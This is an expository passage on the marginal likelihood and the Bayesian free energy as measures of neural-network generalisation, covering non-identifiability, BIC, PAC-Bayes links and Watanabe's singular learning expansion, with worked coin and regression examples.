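# Marginal likelihood and free energy as measures of generalisation in deep networks, and where Watanabe's asymptotics hold and fail

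## What are the marginal likelihood, the free energy and non-identifiability?

In Bayesian statistics, the marginal likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to a set of data before its parameter values are chosen. The free energy is minus the logarithm of that probability. Both quantities are much older than deep learning, but they bear on a question that deep learning has made pressing, which is what number we could use to judge how well a large neural network will predict new examples. The question arises because such a network can fit its training data in countless ways, and these fits give widely different predictions on other data.

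*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey written for mathematicians, recalls that large networks reach zero training error even on labels that are pure noise, so training error does not measure how well a network generalises. Counting parameters does not help much either, since a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. The free energy is a candidate because it depends on the whole spread of parameter settings, not only on the one that training reached. Sumio Watanabe worked out how the free energy behaves for models such as neural networks as the amount of data grows. People often misstate the conditions under which his result holds, usually because they confuse the definitions.

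### From likelihood to free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x \mid w)$, one for each setting $w$ of the parameters. A neural network becomes a statistical model once we use its output to define a probability distribution. A classifier already outputs a probability for each class. For a network that outputs real numbers, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses a normal distribution centred on the output.

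Suppose that $n$ training examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$ come independently from a true distribution $q(x)$, which nobody knows. The likelihood of $w$ is the probability that the model at $w$ gives to all of them together, $\prod_i p(X_i \mid w)$. The log loss $L_n(w)$ is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, divided by $n$. Ordinary training searches for a single $w$ that makes it small. (With the normal distribution above, the log loss is half the mean squared error plus a constant.)

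A Bayesian statistician keeps all the settings in play. The prior $\varphi(w)$ is a probability distribution over parameters that expresses which settings are plausible before the data arrive. Multiplying it by the likelihood, and dividing by whatever constant makes the total equal one, gives the posterior:

$$p(w \mid X^n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i \mid w), \qquad Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i \mid w)\,dw .$$

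The constant $Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood over the prior. It is also called the evidence, integrated likelihood or type II likelihood (Mattei, 2019, *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*). Harold Jeffreys based a method of comparing models on it in the 1930s, and David MacKay's 1991 thesis did much to bring it into machine learning. The free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$, so a lower free energy is better. The Bayesian predictive distribution for a new example is the average of the model's predictions over the posterior.

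How good is a prediction? The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution $q$ to a distribution $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx .$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$ is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It equals the average extra log loss from predicting with $p$ when the data follow $q$. The theory repeatedly uses two such divergences. $K(w)$ is the divergence from the true distribution to the model at the single parameter setting $w$. The Bayesian generalisation error $G_n$ is the divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian predictive distribution after $n$ examples. Some works, including *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022), instead use $G_n$ for the log loss of the predictive distribution on new data. This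 differs from the divergence only by the entropy of $q$, which doesn't depend on the model.

Ten tosses of a coin put values on all of this. Take two models. In the first the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn, so any particular sequence of ten tosses has probability 1/1024 and the free energy is 6.9 (in natural logarithms). In the second the probability of heads is an unknown $w$, with every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible beforehand. A sequence with $k$ heads then has likelihood $w^k(1-w)^{10-k}$, and averaging over $w$ gives

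$$Z_{10} = \int_0^1 w^k(1-w)^{10-k}\,dw = \frac{k!\,(10-k)!}{11!}.$$

For six heads, the second model's marginal likelihood is 1/2310 and its free energy is 7.7, so the fair coin's marginal likelihood is about 2.3 times as large. The second model includes a setting, $w = 0.6$, that fits those tosses better than the fair coin does, but its marginal likelihood is an average over all its settings, and most of the others fit badly. For nine heads, the second model's marginal likelihood rises to 1/110, about nine times the fair coin's, and its free energy falls to 4.7.

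The predictions differ as well. After nine heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting setting is $w = 0.9$, while the Bayesian predictive distribution gives heads a probability of 10/12, or about 0.83. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.8, the Bayesian generalisation error is 0.004, and the same divergence for the best-fitting setting is 0.044. If the true probability were 0.9, the divergence for the best-fitting setting would be zero.

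The words "free energy" and "temperature" come from statistical mechanics. A physical system at temperature $T$ occupies a state of energy $E$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Physicists call the normalising constant of these probabilities the partition function, $Z$, and define the free energy as $-T\log Z$. If we replace the energy with $nL_n(w)$, weight the states by the prior and set the temperature to one, the partition function becomes the marginal likelihood, because the likelihood is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. The analogy also gives us the inverse temperature $\beta$, which multiplies the log-likelihood and turns the posterior into a tempered posterior proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}$. Levine describes $\beta$ as a knob. At zero the data have no effect and the prior remains, at one we have the ordinary posterior, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the posterior concentrates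 on the best-fitting parameters. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) interprets the curvature of the free energy in $\beta$ as a specific heat. The "variational free energy" found elsewhere in machine learning is a different quantity, an upper bound on a negative log marginal likelihood.

### Regular and singular models

Nobody can compute the integral $Z_n$ exactly for a network. The classical shortcut, the Laplace approximation, assumes that the likelihood has a single peak shaped like a bell curve and uses the volume under that peak. Dropping the terms that do not grow with $n$ leaves the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which estimates the free energy as $nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{d}{2}\log n$, where $\hat w$ is the best-fitting setting of the $d$ parameters. Whether the likelihood has such a peak depends on two properties of the model.

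A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions. The second property concerns the Fisher information matrix, whose entries are

$$I_{ij}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p(X \mid w)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p(X \mid w)}{\partial w_j}\right],$$

with the average running over data $X$ drawn from the model at $w$. It measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move: a small step $v$ away from $w$ produces a divergence of about $\frac12 v^{\top} I(w)\, v$. If the matrix is not invertible, there is some direction in which a small step changes nothing at this order, and the supposed bell is flat in that direction. A regular model is identifiable and has an invertible Fisher information matrix everywhere. Every other model is singular.

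The coin with unknown $w$ is regular because its Fisher information is $1/(w(1-w))$, which is positive for $0 < w < 1$. Suppose instead that the probability of heads is $\frac12 + w^3$. Different values of $w$ still give different probabilities, so the model is identifiable. But the derivative of $\frac12 + w^3$ is zero at $w = 0$, so the Fisher information is zero there and the model is singular.

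Most singular models of practical interest are also non-identifiable. Yamazaki and Watanabe (2012) illustrate this in *Stochastic Complexity of Bayesian Networks* with two hidden coins. The first coin is picked with probability $a$ and the second otherwise, and they come up heads with probabilities $b_1$ and $b_2$. Suppose the data actually come from a single coin with heads probability $b^*$, and each chosen coin is tossed twice. Three families of settings reproduce the true distribution exactly: always pick the first coin, with $b_1 = b^*$ and $b_2$ anything; always pick the second, with $b_2 = b^*$ and $b_1$ anything; or set $b_1 = b_2 = b^*$, with $a$ anything. These families are three lines in the three-dimensional space of settings, and they cross at two points. (Yamazaki and Watanabe toss the chosen coin only once, so any setting with $ab_1 + (1-a)b_2 = b^*$ works, and the three lines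 are part of a whole surface of solutions.) No bell curve approximates the likelihood well around these lines, especially where they cross.

### Why neural networks are non-identifiable

Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer of $H$ units, which computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j \tanh(u_j x + s_j) + t .$$

Swapping two hidden units, together with all their weights, only reorders the sum, so the function stays the same. Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out this symmetry in 1990. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, flipping the signs of $v_j$, $u_j$ and $s_j$ together also leaves the function unchanged. In a network with ten hidden units, a typical function is therefore given by $2^{10} \times 10!$ different weight settings, about 3.7 billion. These copies are isolated points, and if the likelihood has an ordinary peak at each one, we can apply the Laplace approximation to one peak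 and multiply by the number of copies.

Continuous redundancy is a more serious problem. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any $\lambda > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by the same $\lambda$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Each parameter setting therefore lies on a curve of equivalent settings, and Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher information matrix of such a network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting.

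Rescaling makes one parameter redundant for each hidden unit, and for typical parameter settings this can be the only redundancy. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that if the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two units, the largest number of independent directions in which the function can change is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. (Their title uses "identifiable" more loosely than statisticians do, to mean unique up to swaps and rescalings.) For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, that is 79,410 out of 79,510, so the symmetries that exist everywhere in parameter space account for only about 0.1 per cent of the parameters. They also found whole regions of parameter space with further redundancy, even though no unit could be removed.

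The larger redundancies sit at special settings. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give the smallest example, a network with a single hidden unit:

$$f(x) = \gamma + \delta\,\sigma(\alpha + \beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

When the outgoing weight $\delta$ is zero, the unit no longer affects the output, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can take any values. The derivatives of $f$ with respect to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both contain the factor $\delta$, so they are zero here, as are the corresponding two rows of the Fisher information matrix. Logistic regression, which is the same formula without $\gamma$ and $\delta$, is identifiable. In deeper networks, if a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values without changing the output.

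A zero outgoing weight is one of several ways in which a unit can be redundant. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, works through them for the tanh network above. A unit with zero incoming weight outputs a constant, which the output bias $t$ can absorb. Two units with the same incoming weight and bias act as one, because only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. At settings with such redundancy, called reducible, the equivalent parameters form a connected set instead of scattered points. If the function can be computed with no more than half of the available units, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two of its parameter settings, and the function stays the same along the path.

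Reducible settings make up a vanishingly small part of the parameter space, but learning can still end up near them. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for these tanh networks, a setting is reducible exactly when a smaller network computes the same function. So if a smaller network can represent the truth, every setting that reproduces it is reducible, and the posterior concentrates around those settings as data accumulate.

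The redundancy can also be useful. Chatterjee and Sudijono proved that whenever the average output depends on the input, the network with the lowest squared error over the full distribution predicts better than a constant. By contrast, they showed that for any smooth model satisfying their identifiability conditions, there is some real relationship between input and output for which the model can do no better than a constant.

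### Many parameters, or several distributions

Writers use "non-identifiable" for two largely unrelated situations. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, distinguish them by looking at the parameters that minimise $K(w)$, which bring the model as close as possible to the true distribution.

There may be many such parameters, all giving the same distribution, as in the example of the two hidden coins or in a network with more units than the true distribution requires. The best prediction is still unique, and Watanabe's expansion covers this case.

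The best parameters may instead give different distributions. Suppose that the coin is fair but the model only allows a probability of heads of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. Then 0.4 and 0.6 are equally close to the truth but make different predictions. Nagayasu and Watanabe build a similar case from a single sigmoid unit. The function it has to learn rises, levels off and falls again symmetrically, but the unit can only rise or only fall, so one best fit follows the rise and its mirror image follows the fall. Both models are identifiable in the strict sense, since no two parameters give the same distribution. The best parameters cannot give different distributions when the truth is realisable, meaning that the model reproduces it exactly at some parameter. In that case $K(w)$ is zero at every best parameter, and only the true distribution has a divergence of zero.

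The published wording makes it easy to confuse having many optimal parameters with having many optimal distributions. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) presents Watanabe's expansion as holding under "suitable analytic and identifiability conditions". Nagayasu's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network* (2024), covers the case of several optimal distributions in a chapter on "non-identifiable optimal probability distributions". Watanabe is more explicit, allowing many optimal parameters but assuming that they all give the same distribution.

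Non-identifiable parameters do not by themselves make Watanabe's asymptotic expansion fail. Watanabe proved the expansion to replace the Laplace approximation and the BIC derived from it, which break down when a continuum of parameters gives the same distribution. The common claim that his asymptotics fail for non-identifiable models attributes this breakdown to the wrong formula. His expansion can fail when several different distributions are equally close to the truth, when its technical assumptions are violated, or when there is too little data for the number of parameters.

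## Why should the free energy measure generalisation?

The oldest argument for judging models by their marginal likelihood rests on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. It goes back to Jeffreys, and MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. The probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets must add up to one. A flexible model spreads that probability over many data sets, so each gets little, while a constrained model concentrates it on a few. If both can account for the data equally well, the constrained model usually has the higher marginal likelihood.

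In the coin example, the model with unknown $w$ gives each number of heads from zero to ten a probability of 1/11. The fair coin puts most of its probability near the middle, with 0.21 on six heads and only 0.01 on nine. This is why the fair coin had the higher marginal likelihood after six heads and the lower one after nine.

MacKay also put a size on the penalty for flexibility. Suppose that the posterior is a single bump of width $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ inside a much wider prior of width $\sigma_{\text{prior}}$. The marginal likelihood is then roughly the peak likelihood times the fraction of the prior that the bump covers, so

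$$F_n \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{prior}}}{\sigma_{\text{post}}} .$$

The fraction $\sigma_{\text{post}}/\sigma_{\text{prior}}$ is the Occam factor. The more the data narrow down the parameter, the smaller this factor and the larger the penalty.

The Occam's razor argument doesn't involve new data, so its penalty on flexibility could be too weak or too strong for good prediction. The chain rule of probability gives the exact connection between the free energy and prediction.

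### Predicting one example at a time

Let $Z_i$ be the marginal likelihood of the first $i$ examples, with $Z_0 = 1$. Dividing each by the one before gives

$$\frac{Z_i}{Z_{i-1}} = \int p(X_i \mid w)\,\frac{\varphi(w)\prod_{j<i} p(X_j \mid w)}{Z_{i-1}}\,dw = p(X_i \mid X^{i-1}) .$$

The fraction inside the integral is the posterior after $i-1$ examples. The whole integral is therefore the probability that the Bayesian predictive distribution gives to $X_i$ on the strength of the earlier examples alone. Multiplying the ratios together recovers $Z_n$, and taking minus the logarithm gives

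$$F_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(X_i \mid X^{i-1}) .$$

The free energy is the total log loss of a forecaster who predicts each example from the previous ones and updates the posterior after seeing the answer. In 1984, Philip Dawid called this way of scoring a model "prequential", short for "predictive sequential".

For the coin with unknown $w$, the predictive probability of heads after $k$ heads in $i$ tosses is $(k+1)/(i+2)$. Nine heads followed by a tail therefore have probability

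$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{110},$$

which agrees with the integral computed earlier. If the tail comes first, the individual factors change but their product is still 1/110.

Now average over all the data sets that the true distribution $q$ might produce. One more example raises the free energy by the log loss on that example. The expected loss has two parts. One is the entropy $S = -\int q(x)\log q(x)\,dx$, which even a forecaster who knew $q$ would have to pay, and the other is the divergence from $q$ to the predictive distribution. Hence

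$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}] - \mathbb{E}[F_n] - S, \qquad \mathbb{E}[F_n] = nS + \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}[G_i] .$$

The expected generalisation error is the increase in expected free energy when one example is added, minus a constant that is the same for every model. Watanabe uses this identity to move between the two quantities. It holds at every sample size, for regular and singular models, and whether or not the model can represent the true distribution. It requires only independent examples from a fixed distribution, a prior that does not depend on them, and finite averages. For a single data set, however, the increase in $F_n$ is the loss on the added example, which is a very noisy estimate of the expected increase.

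*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes the generalisation error as the excess loss in going from $n$ to $n+1$ examples. The generalisation error $G_n$ is the excess loss expected on the next example. The paper's description is easy to misread as the improvement that example brings, which is $G_n - G_{n+1}$ and usually far smaller.

"Generalisation" has a narrow meaning in these identities. The new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so the identities don't cover performance on other kinds of input. The predictions also average over the whole posterior, whereas ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights.

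### Code length and cross-validation

The running total also measures how well the model compresses the data. A code built from a probability distribution can store an outcome of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so dividing the free energy by $\log 2$ gives the compressed length of the data in bits. A sequence of ten tosses with nine heads takes 6.8 bits under the coin with unknown $w$ and 10 bits under the fair coin. By the chain rule, the model's code is longer on average than the ideal code for $q$ by the sum of the expected generalisation errors at each step. This is why advocates of "minimum description length" treat learning and compression as the same problem.

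A sender can also transmit the data in two parts, first a parameter setting to limited precision and then the data, encoded with the model at that setting. More precision shortens the second part and lengthens the first. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, analysed this trade-off for singular models. In their code, the length needed to specify a distribution is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space that gives the same distribution to within a tolerance, so distributions that occupy larger regions have shorter descriptions. The best tolerance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. They proved that, for a realisable truth and under some technical conditions, the excess length over the ideal code grows as $\lambda \log n$ to leading order. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as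 the tolerance tightens, and equals half the number of parameters in a regular model.

Cross-validation is the everyday way of estimating generalisation: hold out some of the data, train on the rest and test on what was held out. It also follows from the chain rule. Since $Z_n$ does not depend on the order of the examples, the sum of losses comes out the same for every order, and we can average it over all of them. The term in position $i$ then becomes the average loss on a random example after training on $i-1$ random others. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, used this to prove that

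$$F_n = \sum_{p=1}^{n} C_p ,$$

where $C_p$ is the average log loss per held-out example when we hold out $p$ examples and train on the other $n-p$, over every possible choice of the $p$. They also showed that, under mild conditions, log loss is the only score for which the running total does not depend on the order.

Ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation is the term $C_1$, which tests the model after it has trained on all but one data point. $C_n$ tests the model with no training, so that term depends only on the prior. All the terms count equally, and Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of them come from predictions that use, on average, less than five per cent of the data.

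### PAC-Bayes bounds

The chain rule describes an average over data sets. A PAC-Bayes bound instead gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for the data set at hand. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) To see how the free energy enters, rearrange the definition of the posterior so that $Z_n$ stands alone, take minus the logarithm and average over the posterior:

$$F_n = \mathbb{E}_{w \mid X^n}\big[nL_n(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(w \mid X^n)\,\|\,\varphi(w)\big) .$$

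The first term is the average training loss of parameters drawn from the posterior. The second measures how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior, and is the exact penalty that MacKay's rectangle approximates.

PAC-Bayes bounds contain the same two ingredients. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, showed that with log loss and the right scaling, the distribution over parameters that minimises the bound is the Bayesian posterior, and the bound then depends on the data only through $F_n$. Write $L(w)$ for the expected log loss of parameter $w$ on new data. One of their bounds states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

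$$\mathbb{E}_{w \mid X^n}[L(w)] \le \frac{F_n + \log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{s^2}{2(1-c)} ,$$

where the constants $s$ and $c < 1$ limit how widely the loss may vary. Among models with the same constants, the one with the lowest free energy has the lowest bound.

They illustrated the trade-off by fitting polynomials of degree one to seven to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The divergence from the prior grew with the degree, while the average training loss dropped sharply between degrees two and three and only slightly after that. The free energy was lowest at degree three, and the loss on 1,000 test points tended to rise beyond degree four.

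The last term of the bound does not shrink with more data. In a linear regression with 20 inputs, Germain and colleagues found that it kept the bound about 0.14 above the true loss, even with a million examples. Another of their bounds converges to the true loss, but it was only useful above about 100,000 examples, and the Bayesian posterior does not minimise it. With either bound, a model with a smaller upper bound than another may still have a higher true loss.

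The bound also applies to the average loss of individual parameters drawn from the posterior, whereas the Bayesian predictive distribution averages their predictions first. Averaging first never raises the log loss, so the bound still holds for the predictive distribution, but it doesn't reflect any gain from averaging. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood itself concerns individual posterior samples, since the split above contains only their average training loss. That seems too strong, because the chain rule expresses $F_n$ entirely through averaged predictions. $F_n$ therefore includes any gain from averaging while the forecaster worked through the training data, but it doesn't isolate the gain after all the training data has been seen, which is the part that matters for new data.

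### A running total and its slope

*The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) calls the marginal likelihood an "obvious choice" for comparing models because of its links with cross-validation and PAC-Bayes. Those links are real, but the free energy adds up all the losses since the first example, while the generalisation error depends only on how well the model predicts now. A model that starts badly and learns fast can therefore have a high free energy and a low generalisation error.

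Lotfi and colleagues show this with a model that has one parameter. The data are normal with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean, and the prior on the mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The free energy is

$$F_n = \frac n2\log 2\pi + \frac12\log(1+n\sigma^2) + \frac12\left[\sum_i X_i^2 - \frac{\sigma^2\left(\sum_i X_i\right)^2}{1+n\sigma^2}\right] .$$

Suppose the true mean is 0 and there are 100 examples. Raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 1000 increases the second term from 2.3 to 9.2 and barely changes the third. The free energy rises by about 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), so the marginal likelihood falls by a factor of about a thousand. Of the two parts of the free energy, the average training loss stays almost the same and the divergence from the prior grows from 1.8 to 8.7.

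The predictions hardly change, because 100 examples outweigh either prior. The predictive distribution is normal with variance $1 + 1/(n + 1/\sigma^2)$, which is 1.0099 for the narrow prior and 1.0100 for the wide one. The expected generalisation error is 0.0049 with the narrow prior and 0.0050 with the wide one, both close to $1/(2n)$.

Nearly all of the extra 6.9 nats comes from the first few predictions. With $\sigma = 1000$, the forecaster's first prediction spreads over thousands of units, and its expected log loss is 6.3 nats higher than with $\sigma = 1$. After ten examples the gap in total loss has reached 6.8 nats, and the other ninety add less than 0.1. The early loss stays in the total but does not affect the next prediction.

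Here the narrow prior is at least slightly better on both measures. If the true mean is 3, the narrow prior still has the lower free energy, by 2.4 nats on average, but it pulls the estimate towards 0, which raises its expected generalisation error to 0.0053, against 0.0050 for the wide prior. With 100 examples, the two measures disagree in this way for any true mean between about 1.4 and 3.7.

The early terms can also make the free energy favour the wrong model. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points from a straight line with noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 1 on the coefficients other than the intercept, the free energies were 158.8, 156.3 and 157.8, so the line had the lowest. With a prior variance of 10,000 they were 158.8, 160.8 and 166.9, so the constant had the lowest. Fong and Holmes then started the sum only after training on a tenth of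 the data. The line now had the best score under both priors, and its score hardly depended on the prior. Lotfi and colleagues apply the same remedy to neural networks, after finding cases where networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood had lower test accuracy.

A similar conflict arises between models of different sizes, and a vague prior is not needed to produce it. For large $n$, Watanabe gives the leading terms as

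$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] \approx nL_0 + \lambda\log n, \qquad n\,\big(\mathbb{E}[G_n] + S\big) \approx nL_0 + \lambda ,$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest expected log loss that any parameter of the model achieves. Complexity costs $\log n$ times as much in the free energy as in prediction, and Watanabe concludes that optimising for one is "incompatible" with optimising for the other. Suppose that a regular model has ten more parameters than its rival, so that its $\lambda$ is larger by 5, and its $L_0$ is lower by 0.01. By these formulas the larger model predicts better once there are more than 500 examples, but its free energy is lower only after about 4,200. Between those sizes, choosing by free energy gives the worse predictor. Beyond them the two criteria agree.

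### Choosing a prior

The two criteria conflict most clearly when the model is fixed and only the prior varies, because more data then need not bring them into agreement. For a regular model, Watanabe shows that replacing one proper prior with another changes the free energy by the logarithm of the ratio of their densities at the best parameter. This change does not shrink as $n$ grows, whereas the effect on the expected generalisation error is only of order $1/n^2$. In the normal-mean example, the wide prior's density at 0 is a thousand times lower, which adds $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ to the free energy. With plenty of data, minimising the free energy therefore selects the prior with the highest density at the best-fitting parameter, which is not in general the prior that gives the best predictions.

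Watanabe works out a case with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are both unknown, and a prior with one adjustable constant. As $n$ grows, the value of the constant that minimises the free energy converges to 2, while the value that minimises the leave-one-out loss converges to 4. Predictions may be only slightly worse when the free energy is used to choose the prior. In 200 simulated regressions with 20 points each, choosing a prior constant by free energy gave an average generalisation error of 0.125, against 0.117 for leave-one-out. This comparison put the free energy at a disadvantage, because the best value of the constant made the prior improper (it does not integrate to one), and the marginal likelihood can't be used to judge such a prior.

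*Uncertainty Quantification for Free Energy Calculations by Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (2026), whose title refers to the physical free energy rather than $F_n$, reconstructs a curve from data with a Gaussian process, which is a prior placed directly on functions. Setting the prior's constants by marginal likelihood or by leave-one-out gave similar average curves. However, the model's stated uncertainty grew with more data under the marginal likelihood, while under leave-one-out it tracked the actual errors more consistently.

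If the true parameter were drawn from the prior and the data from the model, that model and prior would minimise both the free energy and the generalisation error on average. The free energy is also the right quantity for some questions other than prediction. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes that the difference in free energy between two hypotheses, each consisting of a model and a prior, gives the most powerful Bayesian test between them.

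All of these results assume that the prior was fixed before the data arrived. Someone who has already seen ten coin tosses can write down a model that gives that exact sequence probability one. Its free energy is zero, the lowest possible for coin tosses, but it contains no information about the eleventh toss. Lotfi and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which a small neural network supplies the mean of a Gaussian process. Training that network to maximise the marginal likelihood made it overfit, and its predictions were confident and wrong away from the training points.

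In a PAC-Bayes bound, comparing $k$ models chosen in advance adds $\log k$ to the free energy, which is a small increase when there are few candidates. When gradient descent tunes the prior over a continuous range, the number of candidates is infinite and the bound no longer applies.

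## How does Watanabe's expansion deal with non-identifiable parameters?

With plenty of data, only parameters close to the best ones contribute much to the marginal likelihood. Watanabe's expansion uses the volume of the region these parameters occupy, whatever its shape, whereas the Laplace approximation and BIC treat the region as a small ellipsoid around a single point.

### The Laplace approximation and BIC

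Suppose that the log loss has a single minimum $\hat w$ well inside the parameter space. Its slope is zero there, so to second order

$$nL_n(w) \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac n2\,(w-\hat w)^{\top} J\,(w-\hat w),$$

where $J$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_n$ at $\hat w$. If all the eigenvalues of $J$ are positive, the log loss is a bowl and the likelihood is a bell curve whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The prior hardly changes across such a narrow bell, so we can treat it as the constant $\varphi(\hat w)$. What remains is a Gaussian integral:

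$$Z_n \approx e^{-nL_n(\hat w)}\,\varphi(\hat w)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}(\det J)^{-1/2} .$$

Taking minus the logarithm gives

$$F_n \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac d2\log n - \frac d2\log 2\pi + \frac12\log\det J - \log\varphi(\hat w) .$$

BIC, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, keeps only the first two terms of the expansion. Each parameter adds a penalty of $\frac12\log n$ because the share of the prior under the posterior's Gaussian peak shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in every direction.

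This works well for regular models. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, note that the error of the full formula shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Even ten tosses of the coin with unknown $w$ are enough for a good approximation. For six heads in ten tosses, the exact free energy is 7.75, the full formula gives 7.68 and BIC gives 7.88.

### A valley instead of a bowl

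Now take a network with one input, one linear hidden unit and one output, which computes $f(x) = abx$. Let the prior be uniform on the square $[-1,1]^2$, let the noise have variance 1, and let the inputs have mean square 2. Suppose that the output is in fact pure noise and has nothing to do with the input. Then

$$K(a,b) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(abx)^2\big] = a^2b^2 ,$$

a function that Levine also uses as an example. It is zero whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so the best parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. They all give the same distribution.

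The Hessian of $K$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2b^2 & 4ab\\ 4ab & 2a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At a point $(0,b)$ on the vertical line, $J$ has eigenvalues $2b^2$ and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the line, in which $K$ is constant. The Gaussian integral in that direction is $\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{0}\,db$, which is infinite, and the formula for $Z_n$ correspondingly divides by $\det J = 0$. Yet the true marginal likelihood is finite, because it is an average over the prior and the line ends at the edge of the square. BIC is also finite here, but only because Schwarz dropped the infinite term.

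If the best parameters formed a smooth curve or surface with the same number $d'$ of curved directions at every point, we could apply the Gaussian integral to those directions alone and get a penalty of $\frac{d'}{2}\log n$. Murfet and colleagues call such cases minimally singular, and $d'$ is then the effective number of parameters. Our network has $d' = 1$ away from the origin. At the origin, however, both eigenvalues are zero, so there is no quadratic term to integrate.

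The crossing matters because the valley widens towards it. For a fixed $b$, integrating $e^{-na^2b^2}$ over $a$ gives approximately $\sqrt{\pi/n}\,/\,|b|$. The integral of $1/|b|$ along the line diverges logarithmically at the origin. Because the square limits $a$, it cuts off the divergence where $|b|$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, which leaves a factor of $\log n$ that we could not predict by counting directions.

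### What Watanabe proved

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the expansion as

$$F_n = \underbrace{nL_n(w_0)}_{\text{fit}} + \underbrace{\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n}_{\text{complexity}} + O_p(1) .$$

Here $w_0$ is any parameter that minimises $K$, and $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ and the multiplicity $m$ come from the prior probability $V(\varepsilon)$ of the parameters with $K(w)\le\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$,

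$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c$. (If the truth is not realisable, we first subtract from $K$ its minimum value.)

The theorem assumes a closed and bounded parameter set, log-likelihood ratios that are analytic in the parameters (locally equal to their power series), and a smooth prior that, wherever it reaches zero, does so as an analytic function would. All the best parameters must give the same distribution, and the model must have relatively finite variance, which holds automatically when some parameter gives the true distribution. The theorem doesn't require identifiable parameters or an invertible Hessian.

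For a regular model, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, so the growing terms are those of BIC. In general, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$ if the prior is positive at the best parameters. This is because $K$ can rise no faster than quadratically from its minimum, so the near-optimal region contains a ball of radius proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. However, Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, vanishes at the singularities, and Watanabe notes that $\lambda$ is then at least $d/2$.

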